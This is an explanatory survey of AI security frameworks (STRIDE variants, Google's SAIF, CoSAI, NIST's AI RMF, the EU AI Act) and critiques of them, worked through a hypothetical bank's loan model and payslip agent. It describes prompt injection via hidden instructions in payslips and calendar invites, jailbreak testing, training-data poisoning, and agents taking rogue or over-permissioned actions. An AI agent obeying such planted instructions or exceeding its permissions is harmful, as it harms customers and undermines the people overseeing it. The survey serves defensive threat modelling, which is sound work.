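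Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger card, which signs them. The company's platform adds labels and passes the data to an outside platform that trains the model. The relevant threats to the stream of training data were spoofing and tampering. They broke tampering down into a tree with two branches, inserting false readings and flipping the labels on real ones. The signatures rule out inserting false readings but not flipping labels, because the company adds the labels after the card has signed the readings, a gap that a general instruction to sign the data would not have revealed.

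Mauri and Damiani ranked the two threats with DREAD, which scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, and averages the scores. Spoofing scored 5, 2, 4, 2 and 7, an average of 4.0, and tampering scored 7, 2, 6, 2 and 5, an average of 4.4. Both count as medium risks. The difference means little, since they warn that DREAD ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent.

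The energy example lists nine assets and requires confidentiality for none of them. That may be reasonable for readings from power stations. But the general scheme also gives labelled data only authenticity and integrity, even though the definition of confidentiality is about the records in a labelled training set. A bank that copied the scheme would not require confidentiality for its past borrowers' records unless someone added it.

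In *STRIDE-AI* (May 2026), Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used the same name for a different framework, designed mainly for language models. It treats getting a model to ignore its safety training as elevation of privilege. They tested it on a chatbot in a sandbox with 50 malicious prompts, running each three times. The attack success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put customers' emails inside tags that separated them from instructions.

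### Starting from design flaws

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), written for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, starts from a system's design instead of a list of threats. McGraw and colleagues thought the field was repeating the early history of software security. In the 1990s, engineers fixed one publicised bug after another, a habit known as "penetrate and patch", and paid little attention to the bad engineering that produced the bugs.

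Their analysis divides a generic machine learning system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and lists 78 risks. Some require an adversary, while others come from mistakes by well-meaning engineers that an adversary may later exploit. The top ten begins with evasion and poisoning but also includes irreproducible results and overfitting, where a model memorises its training data instead of learning a general pattern. Overfitting is a flaw even without an attack, and it makes evasion easier because a small change to a training example can be enough to fool the model.

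Text encoding is one of the smaller risks. If the bank's software strips accents from names, it may fail to match an applicant called Muñoz to a good repayment record. The applicant then gets a wrong decision without any attack, and STRIDE has no obvious place for the problem. Mauri and Damiani consider some such failures, including unrepresentative data, but they have to assign each one to a STRIDE threat. They classify defective requirements as denial of service, though they note that nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements.

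The Berryville list takes more effort to use because it is long, it covers a generic system, and some of its advice is thin ("Protect your data sources if you can"). McGraw and colleagues meant it as a baseline for engineers who would then analyse their own design.

### One system and three methods

Most methods of this kind come with a worked example by their inventors, which is weak evidence that the methods help anyone else. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tried three methods on a real system at a small or medium-sized company. They searched for candidates in June 2025, found 337 papers, narrowed them to eight and chose the three methods from those.

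The company's system reads emails from customers, including attached PDFs, and writes market reports for them. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes (3 of which use a language model), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside entities. The company rents its language model through Microsoft's cloud. The researchers compared the methods only on the parts that involve generative AI. They list four such processes, one more than in their description of the diagram.

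The first method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), which researchers at Ericsson wrote with 6G mobile networks in mind. It sorts a system's assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and possible mitigations for each.

Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss (2024) proposed the second method in *ADMIn*. (The Kumar who worked on the 2026 comparison is a different person.) They argued that methods based on assets suit developers, but may not suit organisations that buy AI software. ADMIn is based on attacks instead. The team takes a standard diagram of how AI software is developed, deletes the steps that don't apply, adds any that are missing, and checks each one against a list of attacks on data, models and inputs. The results still depend on who takes part. Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of a pothole detector, who accepted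 that someone could intercept its data but set the threat aside because they trusted their cloud provider.

The third method is ThreatFinderAI, a web tool that von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues present in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024). The user draws the system using a set of 72 symbols for things such as prompts and trained models. The tool recognises the assets in the drawing and looks up matching threats and countermeasures in several knowledge bases, including MITRE ATLAS.

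Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared the results with the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks for language model applications. The process that handles PDFs is a useful example because it resembles the bank's payslip agent. It receives an attachment from outside the company and passes on a status message and some metadata about the attachment.

With the Ericsson method, the researchers found that an outsider might infer sensitive data through the model, that someone might poison the model or the incoming attachments, and that oversized files could overload the process. The method's threats also include evasion, which the researchers describe as manipulating inputs to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. This seems very similar to prompt injection, but they did not credit the method with identifying prompt injection. They matched threats to OWASP categories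 only where they thought the match was clear, so part of the difference between the methods may be due to wording.

ADMIn lists prompt injection by name. It also led the researchers to identify the metadata as a place where information could leak. They left out the status message, which contains little information about the customer.

To use ThreatFinderAI, they had to redraw the system in the tool's own notation and then match the results back to the original diagram. The tool found prompt injection too, and located the risk of disclosure in both the process and the metadata.

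| OWASP category | Ericsson method | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Not found | Process | Process |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Process | Metadata | Process and metadata |
| Data and model poisoning | Process and attachments | Process and attachments | Attachments and metadata |
| Unbounded consumption | Process | Process | Process |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Not found | Not found | Not found |
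| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

None of the methods found another category elsewhere in the system. The study concludes that ThreatFinderAI had the broadest coverage, but ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each found four categories, and the Ericsson method found three. Using two of the three methods, the bank would have identified by name the threat of an instruction hidden in a payslip.

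STRIDE's categories caused little trouble here because the researchers translated everything into OWASP's terms. Comparison would be harder without a common list. Kumar and colleagues class evasion as spoofing, while Marshall and colleagues liken one form of it to an outsider gaining elevated privileges. Two teams at the bank could therefore find the same brokers and put them in different STRIDE categories.

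### What all three methods missed

Five of the nine applicable categories were not found. Two of those five, excessive agency and supply chain risks, now rank third and fourth on OWASP's list.

The company depends on an outside supplier for its language model, which creates a supply chain risk. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues point out that none of the methods has symbols or threat lists for components such as third-party machine learning libraries. ThreatFinderAI found no threats in this category, even though it searches ATLAS, which covers supply chain attacks fairly well. This is probably because the tool looks up threats only for what the user has drawn, so it would miss the supplier if the drawing left it out. The Berryville analysis, six years older, includes a form of this risk in its top ten, where a system is built on a base model that someone has already compromised.

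Excessive agency is also hard to see in a data flow diagram, because the arrows don't show permissions. An arrow from the payslip agent to the application database shows that the agent writes to it, but not whether the agent could also delete records or change someone else's application. The team would have to add permissions to the diagram or review them separately.

Misinformation could start when a language model misreads a customer's PDF, and spread when an employee sends out the resulting report without checking it. A misread payslip can lead to the same wrong decision about a bank's applicant as a forged one. The study recommends that future methods trace where a flawed output could go and who is responsible for checking it. Microsoft's newer guidance on threat modelling for AI moves in this direction by including overreliance and persuasive but incorrect outputs among the risks to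 consider.

### What the company's developers thought

Seven members of the development team read a report on the results and rated each method against seven criteria on a six-point scale. They rated ThreatFinderAI best on all seven, and especially well for finding threats specific to generative AI and for the effort required. All three methods did worst on threats that involve people's behaviour.

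The developers considered prompt injection, data poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable findings. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". ADMIn had found prompt injection and the Ericsson method hadn't, yet the developers rated the Ericsson method higher both for identifying important threats and for raising ones they would otherwise have missed. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest that ADMIn scored lower because a third of it concerns attacks on models, which mattered less to a company that doesn't train its own, and because the other two methods describe threats in more detail. The result fits poorly with Kumar and colleagues' presentation of ADMIn as an alternative to methods that might not suit buyers of AI software. It also suggests that developers' ratings are a poor guide to how many threats a method finds.

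The developers said that to adopt such a method, they would want templates, a short training session, clear ownership, and a connection to the ticketing system where they already track their work.

The ratings are weak evidence of how the methods would work in practice. The researchers did the threat modelling, so the developers were judging the effort of something they had not tried. The ratings also came from a single team assessing a single system. The coverage results are limited too, because a category counts as found whether or not anyone could carry out the attack. The study did not include plain STRIDE as a baseline, so it cannot show how much the newer methods improve on it. Earlier research cited in the study found STRIDE relatively slow and prone to missing threats.

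### A test with people who are not security experts

Von der Assen and colleagues had earlier tested ThreatFinderAI with users. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on that data. They worked by hand from reports and academic papers and identified 44 threats. Seven participants without security expertise then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool.

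The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found all the relevant threats. They were the two with master's degrees in data science, plus a software graduate and a pharmacist who had little or no understanding of AI. Another software graduate, an information systems graduate and a lawyer missed some. The paper takes this as evidence that knowledge of AI helps. That is plausible, but the pharmacist's success shows that it isn't essential, and seven people are too few to settle the question.

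The test was also easier than it sounds. ThreatFinderAI contains 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found, so participants only had to recognise relevant threats, not think of them. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have found all 44. The paper notes that users still have to discard the less relevant threats, but it doesn't report how many they kept by mistake. A bank with limited staff needs that figure too, because every irrelevant threat takes up time.

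In a second trial, a legal advisory company used the tool to decide whether a language model should draft its objection letters. The company chose confidentiality as its main goal and customer data as its main asset. The tool then displayed four of the ten assets in the drawing. It suggested six threats to the customer data, which the user narrowed to three by removing those that arise only during model development. Two were new: sensitive data could leak through the prompt or appear in the model's output. The countermeasures included removing names from the text before it reached the model and having a person review each letter.

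ThreatFinderAI also estimated the cost of the residual risk. The company thought it might lose customers over a leak up to five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool randomly drew the number of incidents and the size of the losses 100,000 times, which gave a middle estimate of about 1.8 million francs. Von der Assen and colleagues call their results annualised, but the 1.8 million looks more like a ten-year total, since five losses of 500,000 francs come to 2.5 million. They acknowledge that there is too little data to show whether such estimates are right.

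The company gave the letters' accuracy a lower priority because an adviser would check each one. A client whose objection failed because the adviser skimmed a bad draft might have chosen a different goal, which would have led the tool to highlight different threats. The bank would also have to choose its goal at the first step. If it entered reliable scores as its goal and the loan model as its main asset, the tool would list threats to those first and threats to past borrowers' secrecy further down.

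## Google's Secure AI Framework and the division of controls

Threat modelling gives the bank a list of threats, but the bank still needs measures against them and someone to carry out each measure. Google built its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) around those two needs and introduced it in 2023 as a public version of the framework it uses for its own AI. The current version maps a typical AI system and lists 15 risks and 24 controls. It links each risk to the controls that reduce it and to the party that should apply them.

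### Six elements and a map

SAIF began as six recommendations, which Google calls core elements. For the bank they would mean roughly this:

1. Extend existing security measures, such as access restrictions, to models and training data.
2. Include AI systems in the monitoring that detects attacks.
3. Automate defences so that they keep pace with threats.
4. Apply the same controls across the whole organisation.
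5. Adjust controls quickly when tests or incidents reveal a weakness.
6. Judge an AI system's risks in the context of the business process around it.

An auditor would struggle to establish whether the bank had followed this advice. The map and the controls are more specific.

Google's *SAIF risk map components* describes four areas. The data area covers the sources of the records, the steps that clean them and the final training set. The infrastructure area covers code, the training process, storage and the servers that run the finished model. The model area includes filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and the application area covers the product that uses the model, along with any agents.

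The lower half of the map shows how a company develops a model, and the upper half shows how a company uses one. Google calls these companies Model Creators and Model Consumers, so a "consumer" here is a business, not a member of the public. For the loan model, the outside developer is the creator and the bank is the consumer. If the bank retrains the model on its own borrowers' data, it becomes a creator too.

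Google's *Risks* divides the 15 risks as follows:

| Who can mitigate | Risks |
|---|---|
| Model Creators | Data poisoning; unauthorised training data; tampering with a model's source; excessive handling of user data |
| Both | Theft of model files; tampering with deployment; prompt injection; evasion; disclosure of sensitive data; inference of sensitive data |
| Model Consumers | Denial of service; copying a model through queries; insecure integrated components; insecure output; rogue actions by agents |

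Unlike NIST's taxonomy, the list includes the theft of model files.

Google sometimes makes one party responsible for a risk that would harm another. Copying the loan model through queries harms its developer, but Google assigns that risk to the model's consumer, the bank, whose application answers the queries and can limit them. The bank has little reason to spend money on such limits unless its contract with the developer requires them.

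### A poisoned training set

Suppose the clerk at the company that supplies repayment records poisons the data by marking good loans in one district as defaults. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters a system, where people can notice it and where they can act. An attacker can poison data before a company collects it, during processing or training, or in storage. Staff may notice the poisoning while filtering the data or evaluating the model, or only later, when the model gives strange results. Prevention belongs early in development, and Google assigns it to the Model Creator, in this case the outside developer.

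Google links poisoning to five controls, which Google's *Controls* defines in a sentence each. Against the clerk, they would probably work like this:

| Control | What it requires | Effect on the clerk's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Detect and remove or repair poisoned data | Could catch it, if the false defaults look unusual |
| Access controls | Minimise internal access to data and models | None, because the clerk works for another company |
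| Integrity management | Protect data, models and code from tampering, in a way others can verify | Preserves the records as they arrived, including the false ones |
| Inventory management | Track all data, code and models | Shows which models to retrain once someone discovers the fraud |
| Secure-by-default tooling | Use software and hardware with safe default settings | None |

Of the five controls, only sanitization could stop the clerk, and Google defines it by the desired result without giving a method. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that carefully chosen examples can create subtle biases that are hard to detect. The developer could therefore apply all five controls and still deliver a model that refuses creditworthy applicants from the district.

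One problem with this division of duties is that the strange refusals would appear at the bank, which has no specific duty concerning poisoning, although Google expects both parties to detect threats and respond to incidents. Google's two lists are also slightly inconsistent. In the list of risks, Google assigns poisoning to creators alone, but in the list of controls, it extends four of the five controls to consumers that store models themselves. Neither list includes a role for the clerk's employer.

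### Controls for agents

Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* announced SAIF 2.0, which adds guidance on agents. Google's *Focus on Agents* breaks an agent into four parts: a part that collects instructions and data; a reasoning core that plans; an orchestration layer with memory, tools and retrieved documents; and a part that displays the result.

Google's guidance on AI agents focuses on two risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and rogue actions. A rogue action is anything an agent does that nobody intended, whether or not an attacker is involved. Google's examples include an agent that emails the wrong person named Mike and one that opens a front door because of a rule hidden in a calendar invitation. ATLAS would cover only the second example, because it involves an attacker.

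Google assigns three controls to the consumer:

- Users approve any action that changes their data or that the agent takes on their behalf.
- The agent has only the permissions its current task requires.
- Logs record the agent's actions, use of tools and reasoning.

Starting from controls can reduce risks that a team has failed to identify. The three threat-modelling methods in the previous section all missed excessive agency. A bank that followed the rule on permissions by limiting its payslip agent to the fields of one loan application would reduce that risk even if its own team had missed it too.

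These controls follow the principles in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) that agents should have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The paper recommends combining fixed rules enforced outside the model with defences that rely on the model's judgement, because neither is sufficient alone. It also acknowledges that the autonomy that makes agents useful increases the risk. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the paper calls its framework "aspirational".

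The two parts of SAIF leave a gap in how they cover retrieved documents. If the payslip agent looks up lending rules in a shared folder, someone could change a rule there. Google's guidance on agents calls this data poisoning, but the general list assigns poisoning to the creator, and its sanitization control covers only training and evaluation data. The bank runs the folder, so it would have to recognise that it is responsible for protecting the documents there.

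### The Coalition for Secure AI and its review

Google now develops this material alongside the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's *Addressing What’s Next in Securing Enterprise AI* dates the coalition's launch to July 2024 and counts more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. Google gave the coalition the data behind SAIF in September 2025 (CoSAI, *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025), and the coalition now maintains its own version of the risk map.

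Two months earlier, the coalition had approved a review of existing frameworks. CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) sets out to help defenders find the frameworks that suit their roles. It sorts those roles into five groups: strategic leaders, engineers who build protections, operations staff who watch for attacks, compliance staff, and red teams. Its main verdicts are:

| Framework | Useful for | Weakness |
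|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Governing AI risks systematically | Few specifics on reducing them |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Securing access to AI systems | No recommendations on integrating AI |
| MITRE ATLAS | Understanding how attackers work | Lacks defensive countermeasures |
| OWASP's list for language models | Advice that developers can use at once | Narrow scope; poor fit with company-wide risk management |
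| Amazon's Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix | Dividing responsibility under different forms of deployment | Little technical detail |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Finding risks, with more than 1,000 entries | Minimal guidance on mitigation |

Frameworks match roles only loosely. CoSAI associates strategic frameworks with boards and OWASP's list with application security teams. It finds that security teams have to improvise between broad advice such as "establish AI governance" and specific techniques such as "implement gradient masking", which hides the gradients that attackers use. CoSAI's assessments rest on the judgement of contributors who mostly work for technology and security companies. Its assessment of ATLAS seems too harsh, since ATLAS does list mitigations, though fairly general ones. The review mentions Google's framework only in passing and does not assess it.

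CoSAI names four areas that need investment:

- Many companies don't know which AI systems they have.
- Their incident plans don't explain how to contain a poisoned model.
- They model threats to AI with methods made for ordinary software.
- Their "zero trust" designs, which check every request instead of trusting anyone inside the network, assume fixed identities and predictable behaviour.

On threat modelling, according to the review, "Organizations throw controls at AI without strategy." They then overprotect some things and leave serious weaknesses open. CoSAI has since worked on two of the other gaps, with an incident response framework in *Defending AI Systems* (2025) and a paper on zero trust announced in September 2026.

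The coalition limits its work to security and excludes fairness, bias detection and consumer privacy. Its scope would include an attack on the applicants from one district, as tampering, but not whether the bank treats those applicants fairly. Unfair treatment therefore could not have appeared as a gap in the review.

### From two parties to eight

The review also found that many organisations could not say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision. CoSAI tries to answer this in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which divides a system into five layers (business use, information, application, platform and model provider) and replaces Google's two parties with eight roles. One of these is the data provider, whose duties include checking the quality of data and tracking its origin.

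The framework's main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Its example is a prompt injection that makes a chatbot reveal personal data. If a payslip made the bank's agent do the same, the duties would fall as follows:

- The model provider answers for the language model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits the damage.
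- The application developer answers for guardrails, input checks and limits on the data the agent can reach.
- The bank answers for classifying its data, deciding what the agent may see and having a plan for incidents.

This would make it harder for the parties to blame one another. But the framework does not apply its rule strictly. It assigns input validation to both application developers and the companies that serve models, and it divides responsibility for the safety of agents' tools between a "primary" and a "supporting" party. The bank would have to settle those overlaps in its contracts. Companies that make models, including Meta and Anthropic, helped write the framework, so they had an interest in how it divided responsibilities. Still, it makes sense to make the people who connect the model to the database responsible for the limits on data.

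A contract between suppliers does not determine what a company owes its customers. CoSAI's *Who’s Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* describes how Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but it lost and had to pay the passenger $812.02.

The eight roles include people who use AI systems but not people who are only subject to their decisions. An applicant whose payslip the agent reads has no role and depends on the bank's governance staff to protect their interests.

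### Controls and security goals

Controls suit the way organisations work because a company can buy many of them, assign them to a department or supplier, and check them. Google Cloud matches its own products to SAIF's risks, which benefits both customers and Google. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has taken the assigning and checking of controls much further than Google. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) describes a matrix of 247 control objectives divided among five roles. The accompanying *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* instructs auditors to read the licences for training data and the contracts with the companies that supply it. An auditor could confirm that the loan model's developer has a contract with the credit bureau, but could not tell from the contract that a clerk had altered the records.

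Having every control in place does not show that any particular goal is met. Past borrowers, for example, need protection from membership inference. Google classes this attack as sensitive data disclosure, and one of the controls for it is technology that minimises, de-identifies or restricts personal data. The developer could satisfy that wording by deleting every name and address from the training records, but the attack would still work for someone who already knew a borrower's income and debts. Stronger methods limit how much any single record can affect the model, but the control doesn't require them.

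The list can also lead a company to choose the wrong measure. Google's risk page lists adversarial training and testing as the only specific control for evasion. The bank would do better against the loan brokers by verifying declared incomes, which is not among the 24 controls.

Defenders of control lists can reply that the lists are a minimum on which each organisation builds. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire that selects relevant risks, supports this reading by presenting controls as measures that "may help". SAIF also includes red teaming to look for remaining weaknesses, and a control for measuring and monitoring residual risk. Microsoft's *AI risk assessment* similarly advises organisations to rate each control by the business impact of leaving it out, and allows them to substitute another. Google's implementation guide begins with the business problem, and uses credit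 risk models as an example of systems that need extra care because of their effect on consumers.

The reply works well for basic failures. For instance, SAIF's control on application access addresses the missing permission check behind the ShadowRay attacks. The reply works less well when nobody can tell how much protection the minimum standard provides. In its questionnaire, Google asks whether a company performs adversarial testing, and a bank can truthfully answer yes whether its model withstood nearly every attack or hardly any. To learn whether the district's applicants are safe, the developer would have to plant false defaults in a copy of the training data, check whether sanitization finds them, and measure how many good applicants the resulting model rejects.

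## Policy frameworks and what an audit of them found

Policy frameworks deal with decisions about ordering a test like that, paying for it and judging whether the result is good enough. The main American one is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law. It is voluntary, and organisations of any size and in any industry can use it. It covers every kind of harm from AI, so attacks are only a small part of it.

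### Four functions and seven characteristics

NIST treats a risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. It divides the work of managing risks into four functions:

- Govern means setting up the policies, roles and training that the rest of the work depends on. Executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks, and the organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems.
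- Map means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and which parts come from outside suppliers. By the end, the organisation should know enough to decide whether to build or use the system at all.
- Measure means testing the system before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- Manage means ranking the risks and choosing whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It includes plans for responding to incidents.

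NIST lists 72 outcomes under these functions and states each outcome in a sentence or two. An organisation can choose the ones that suit its needs and resources, and NIST does not regard the full list as a checklist.

In the case of the clerk who falsifies repayment records, the bank would list the clerk's employer under Map as an outside data source with its own risks. Under Measure, it would have reason to check results by district, because NIST warns that a harm may affect some subgroups and not others. Under Govern, it would have a contingency plan for failures in high-risk third-party data. The bank would still have to look elsewhere for a way to detect the false defaults.

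The functions serve seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system works as intended and keeps doing so (NIST's term is "valid and reliable"), it is safe, and it is secure and resilient. People can find out how it was built and who is responsible for it, and they can understand how it reaches its results and what those results mean. It also protects privacy, and it is fair, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable and warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect fairness. If a small district has few past borrowers, hiding each borrower's influence on a loan model could worsen its predictions for new applicants there. NIST leaves it to the organisation to settle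 such conflicts openly and justify the choice.

### What NIST asks about security

Only one of the 72 outcomes, Measure 2.7, is specifically about security. It calls for the organisation to evaluate the system's security and resilience and document the result. The preceding outcome, on safety, is stricter because the organisation must also show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance. In Measure 2.7, NIST specifies no attacks to test, no method and no passing score.

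Other parts of the framework address some of this. NIST lists altered inputs, poisoned data and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. It calls a system secure if it maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through protection against unauthorised access and use. This description fits a thief who downloads the model file better than the loan brokers, who submit applications through the same form as everyone else.

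NIST refers readers to its general cybersecurity guidance for further help, but acknowledges in an appendix that the guidance available before 2023 did not comprehensively address evasion, model extraction, membership inference and other attacks on machine learning. NIST has since taken up the subject in its classification of attacks and in separate projects, including its control overlays and Cyber AI Profile.

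The most important decision NIST leaves to the organisation is how much risk to accept. As with Google's questionnaire, a bank can meet the wording no matter how badly its model did in the tests. NIST's reason, which it also gives in its classification of attacks, is that the acceptable level depends on the application. It expects organisations to take their limits from existing laws and industry rules, and to define reasonable ones where none exist. But the bank that sets the limit also pays for better security, while borrowers and applicants bear part of the harm.

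NIST covers those people more fully than the control frameworks do. Its outcomes include letting affected communities report problems and appeal a system's results, and telling them about incidents. However, its outcome on residual risk calls for organisations to document that risk for companies that acquire the system and for end users, and doesn't mention affected individuals, whom NIST treats as a separate category. At the bank, the end user is the loan officer, and the applicant is an affected individual.

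NIST's framework is voluntary, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that US agencies and public buyers increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law also let companies cite it as part of a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. These uses make it more important to know whether following the framework improves anything. NIST postponed that evaluation in 2023 and is now revising the text.

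### A line-by-line audit

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* that many organisations use general AI frameworks as security guides and assume that compliance will protect them. They examined how well three documents serve that purpose. The first is the online Playbook that accompanies NIST's framework and suggests actions for each outcome. The second is the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The third is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), an EU checklist from 2020.

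Five researchers read the documents line by line for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them exactly as written. Each researcher worked alone at first, then the group compared notes and dropped any concern it could not agree on. Agreement between the researchers, corrected for chance, was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual standard for reliable coding.

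The researchers assigned each concern to one of four root causes: vulnerable data, an under-defined process, an ambiguous specification or an unenforceable control. They also rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4.

Four industry experts then reviewed a selection weighted towards the most serious concerns, so they did not see many of the less serious ones. They spent an average of about 65 minutes on the survey. The researchers kept a reviewed concern if at least three of the four experts considered it real or plausible, and excluded 12 based on the experts' answers.

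The audit reports 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's document, 30 in the ICO's and 28 in ALTAI. Under-defined processes account for 60 of them. Some examples show what the auditors objected to:

- NIST uses the phrase "acceptable limits" without defining it.
- NIST is unclear about how to retire a model or component that came from a third party.
- The ICO suggests that organisations map where their data flows but does not require it.
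- ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection without explaining what that is.

Madhavan and colleagues then calculated four metrics. Each concern i has a risk score RSᵢ, its probability multiplied by its severity, with a maximum of 20. A document contains n concerns, of which n_c have root cause c.

Risk Severity Index = Σ RSᵢ / n

Root Cause Vulnerability Score of c = (sum of RSᵢ for concerns with cause c) / (sum of all RSᵢ)

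Attack Vector Potential Index = Σ over all causes of (n_c / n) × (Root Cause Vulnerability Score of c)

Compliance-Security Gap = (number of concerns rated high or extremely high / n) × 100%

| Metric | NIST | ICO toolkit | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 78 | 30 | 28 |
| Risk Severity Index | 10.54 | 10.10 | 9.21 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
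| Compliance-Security Gap | 69.23% | 80.00% | 75.00% |

### What the four numbers measure

The paper's best-known result is that NIST leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. The auditors listed what they considered to be 78 flaws in NIST's text, and 69.23% is the share they rated high or extremely high, not the share of attacks on a list that NIST fails to cover. If they had rated every flaw as minor, the result would have been zero even though the text and the flaws were the same.

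The percentage also doesn't match the paper's counts. It corresponds to 54 serious concerns out of 78, but the section on NIST reports 49, which would be 62.8%. The same calculation gives 63.3% for the ICO toolkit and 60.7% for ALTAI. The mismatch may arise because the paper has two rules for rating concerns. A concern that is likely but only moderately severe counts as medium under the risk matrix but as high under the definition of the gap. With the reported counts, the three documents have nearly equal gaps, which gives little support to the claim that the ICO's is the largest. The paper later gives NIST a gap of 56.41% without explaining the change.

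The average Root Cause Vulnerability Score depends only on how many root causes a framework has concerns under, so it does not measure security. A framework's scores are shares of one total, so they add up to 1, and their average is 1 divided by the number of causes with concerns. NIST and the ICO have concerns under all four causes and get 0.25. ALTAI has none under unenforceable controls, so it gets 0.33. The paper interprets this higher figure as a sign that ALTAI's weaknesses are concentrated.

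The Attack Vector Potential Index does measure concentration, though its name suggests exposure to attack. ALTAI's 28 concerns divide into 19, 5 and 4. If concerns with different causes have similar average scores, the index is roughly the sum of the squared shares:

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51

This matches the published value. A document with one trivial flaw would score 1, the worst possible result, because all its concerns would have the same cause, while one with a hundred grave flaws spread evenly over the four causes would score about 0.25.

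The remaining measure, the Risk Severity Index, at least reflects how serious the auditors thought the concerns were. The three values are close together and depend on judgement. A concern rated 4 for probability and 3 for severity scores 12, but would score 8 if its severity were rated one step lower. Because the index is an average, finding additional minor flaws also lowers it, which improves the document's score.

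### What the audit can and cannot support

Documents that say less also give this kind of audit less to criticize, because each concern refers to a phrase or provision in the text. NIST's document has the most concerns, which Madhavan and colleagues link to its broader coverage. They acknowledge that they did not account for concerns they had missed. The audit doesn't show whether a bank that follows one of the three documents would notice the brokers, the clerk or an attempt at membership inference.

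Another objection is that none of the documents is a catalogue of controls. ALTAI is an ethics checklist, and the ICO wrote its toolkit to help organisations protect personal data. The paper concedes this and says it criticises how organisations rely on the documents, not the documents' original purposes. Its examples of harm also stretch the idea of security, since they include two cases with no attacker: the algorithm that assigned British school grades in 2020 and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car.

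The audit's individual concerns are more useful than its scores. Phrases such as "acceptable limits" allow two banks to do very different things and both claim compliance. NIST would probably answer that it deliberately chose to specify outcomes rather than prescribe methods. That choice is reasonable for a company that wants help thinking about AI, but poor for a bank that wants to know whether a supplier's model is safe to connect. The bank learns very little from hearing that the supplier follows the framework.

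Making a provision easy to enforce would not necessarily solve this problem. The auditors first classified the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer as unenforceable, but the experts changed their minds by pointing out that a company can document the consultation. That record would show only that the consultation took place. If the officer knew nothing about membership inference, the consultation would not make the past borrowers any safer.

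The audit also examines only the documents' text. It assumes that organisations implement each document perfectly and on its own, whereas the bank would combine NIST's framework with its ordinary security controls and its financial regulator's rules. To find out whether the framework helps, researchers would have to compare how many attacks succeed against organisations that use it and against similar ones that don't.

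### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Dhiman, who compares it with NIST's framework while trying to reconcile such policies, explains that the Act sorts AI systems by intended purpose. It prohibits a few practices, imposes most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, and imposes light duties or none on most others. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the loan model would count as high-risk if the bank operated in the EU.

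Article 15 sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The neighbouring articles require risk management, sound data governance, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. A system must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements, and its provider must monitor it after it reaches the market.

The Act divides these duties by role. For the loan model, the outside developer is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank could also become a provider if it changed the system, for example by retraining the model on data about its own borrowers. These roles resemble Google's creators and consumers, but they are legal roles, so a company cannot escape one by leaving it out of a contract.

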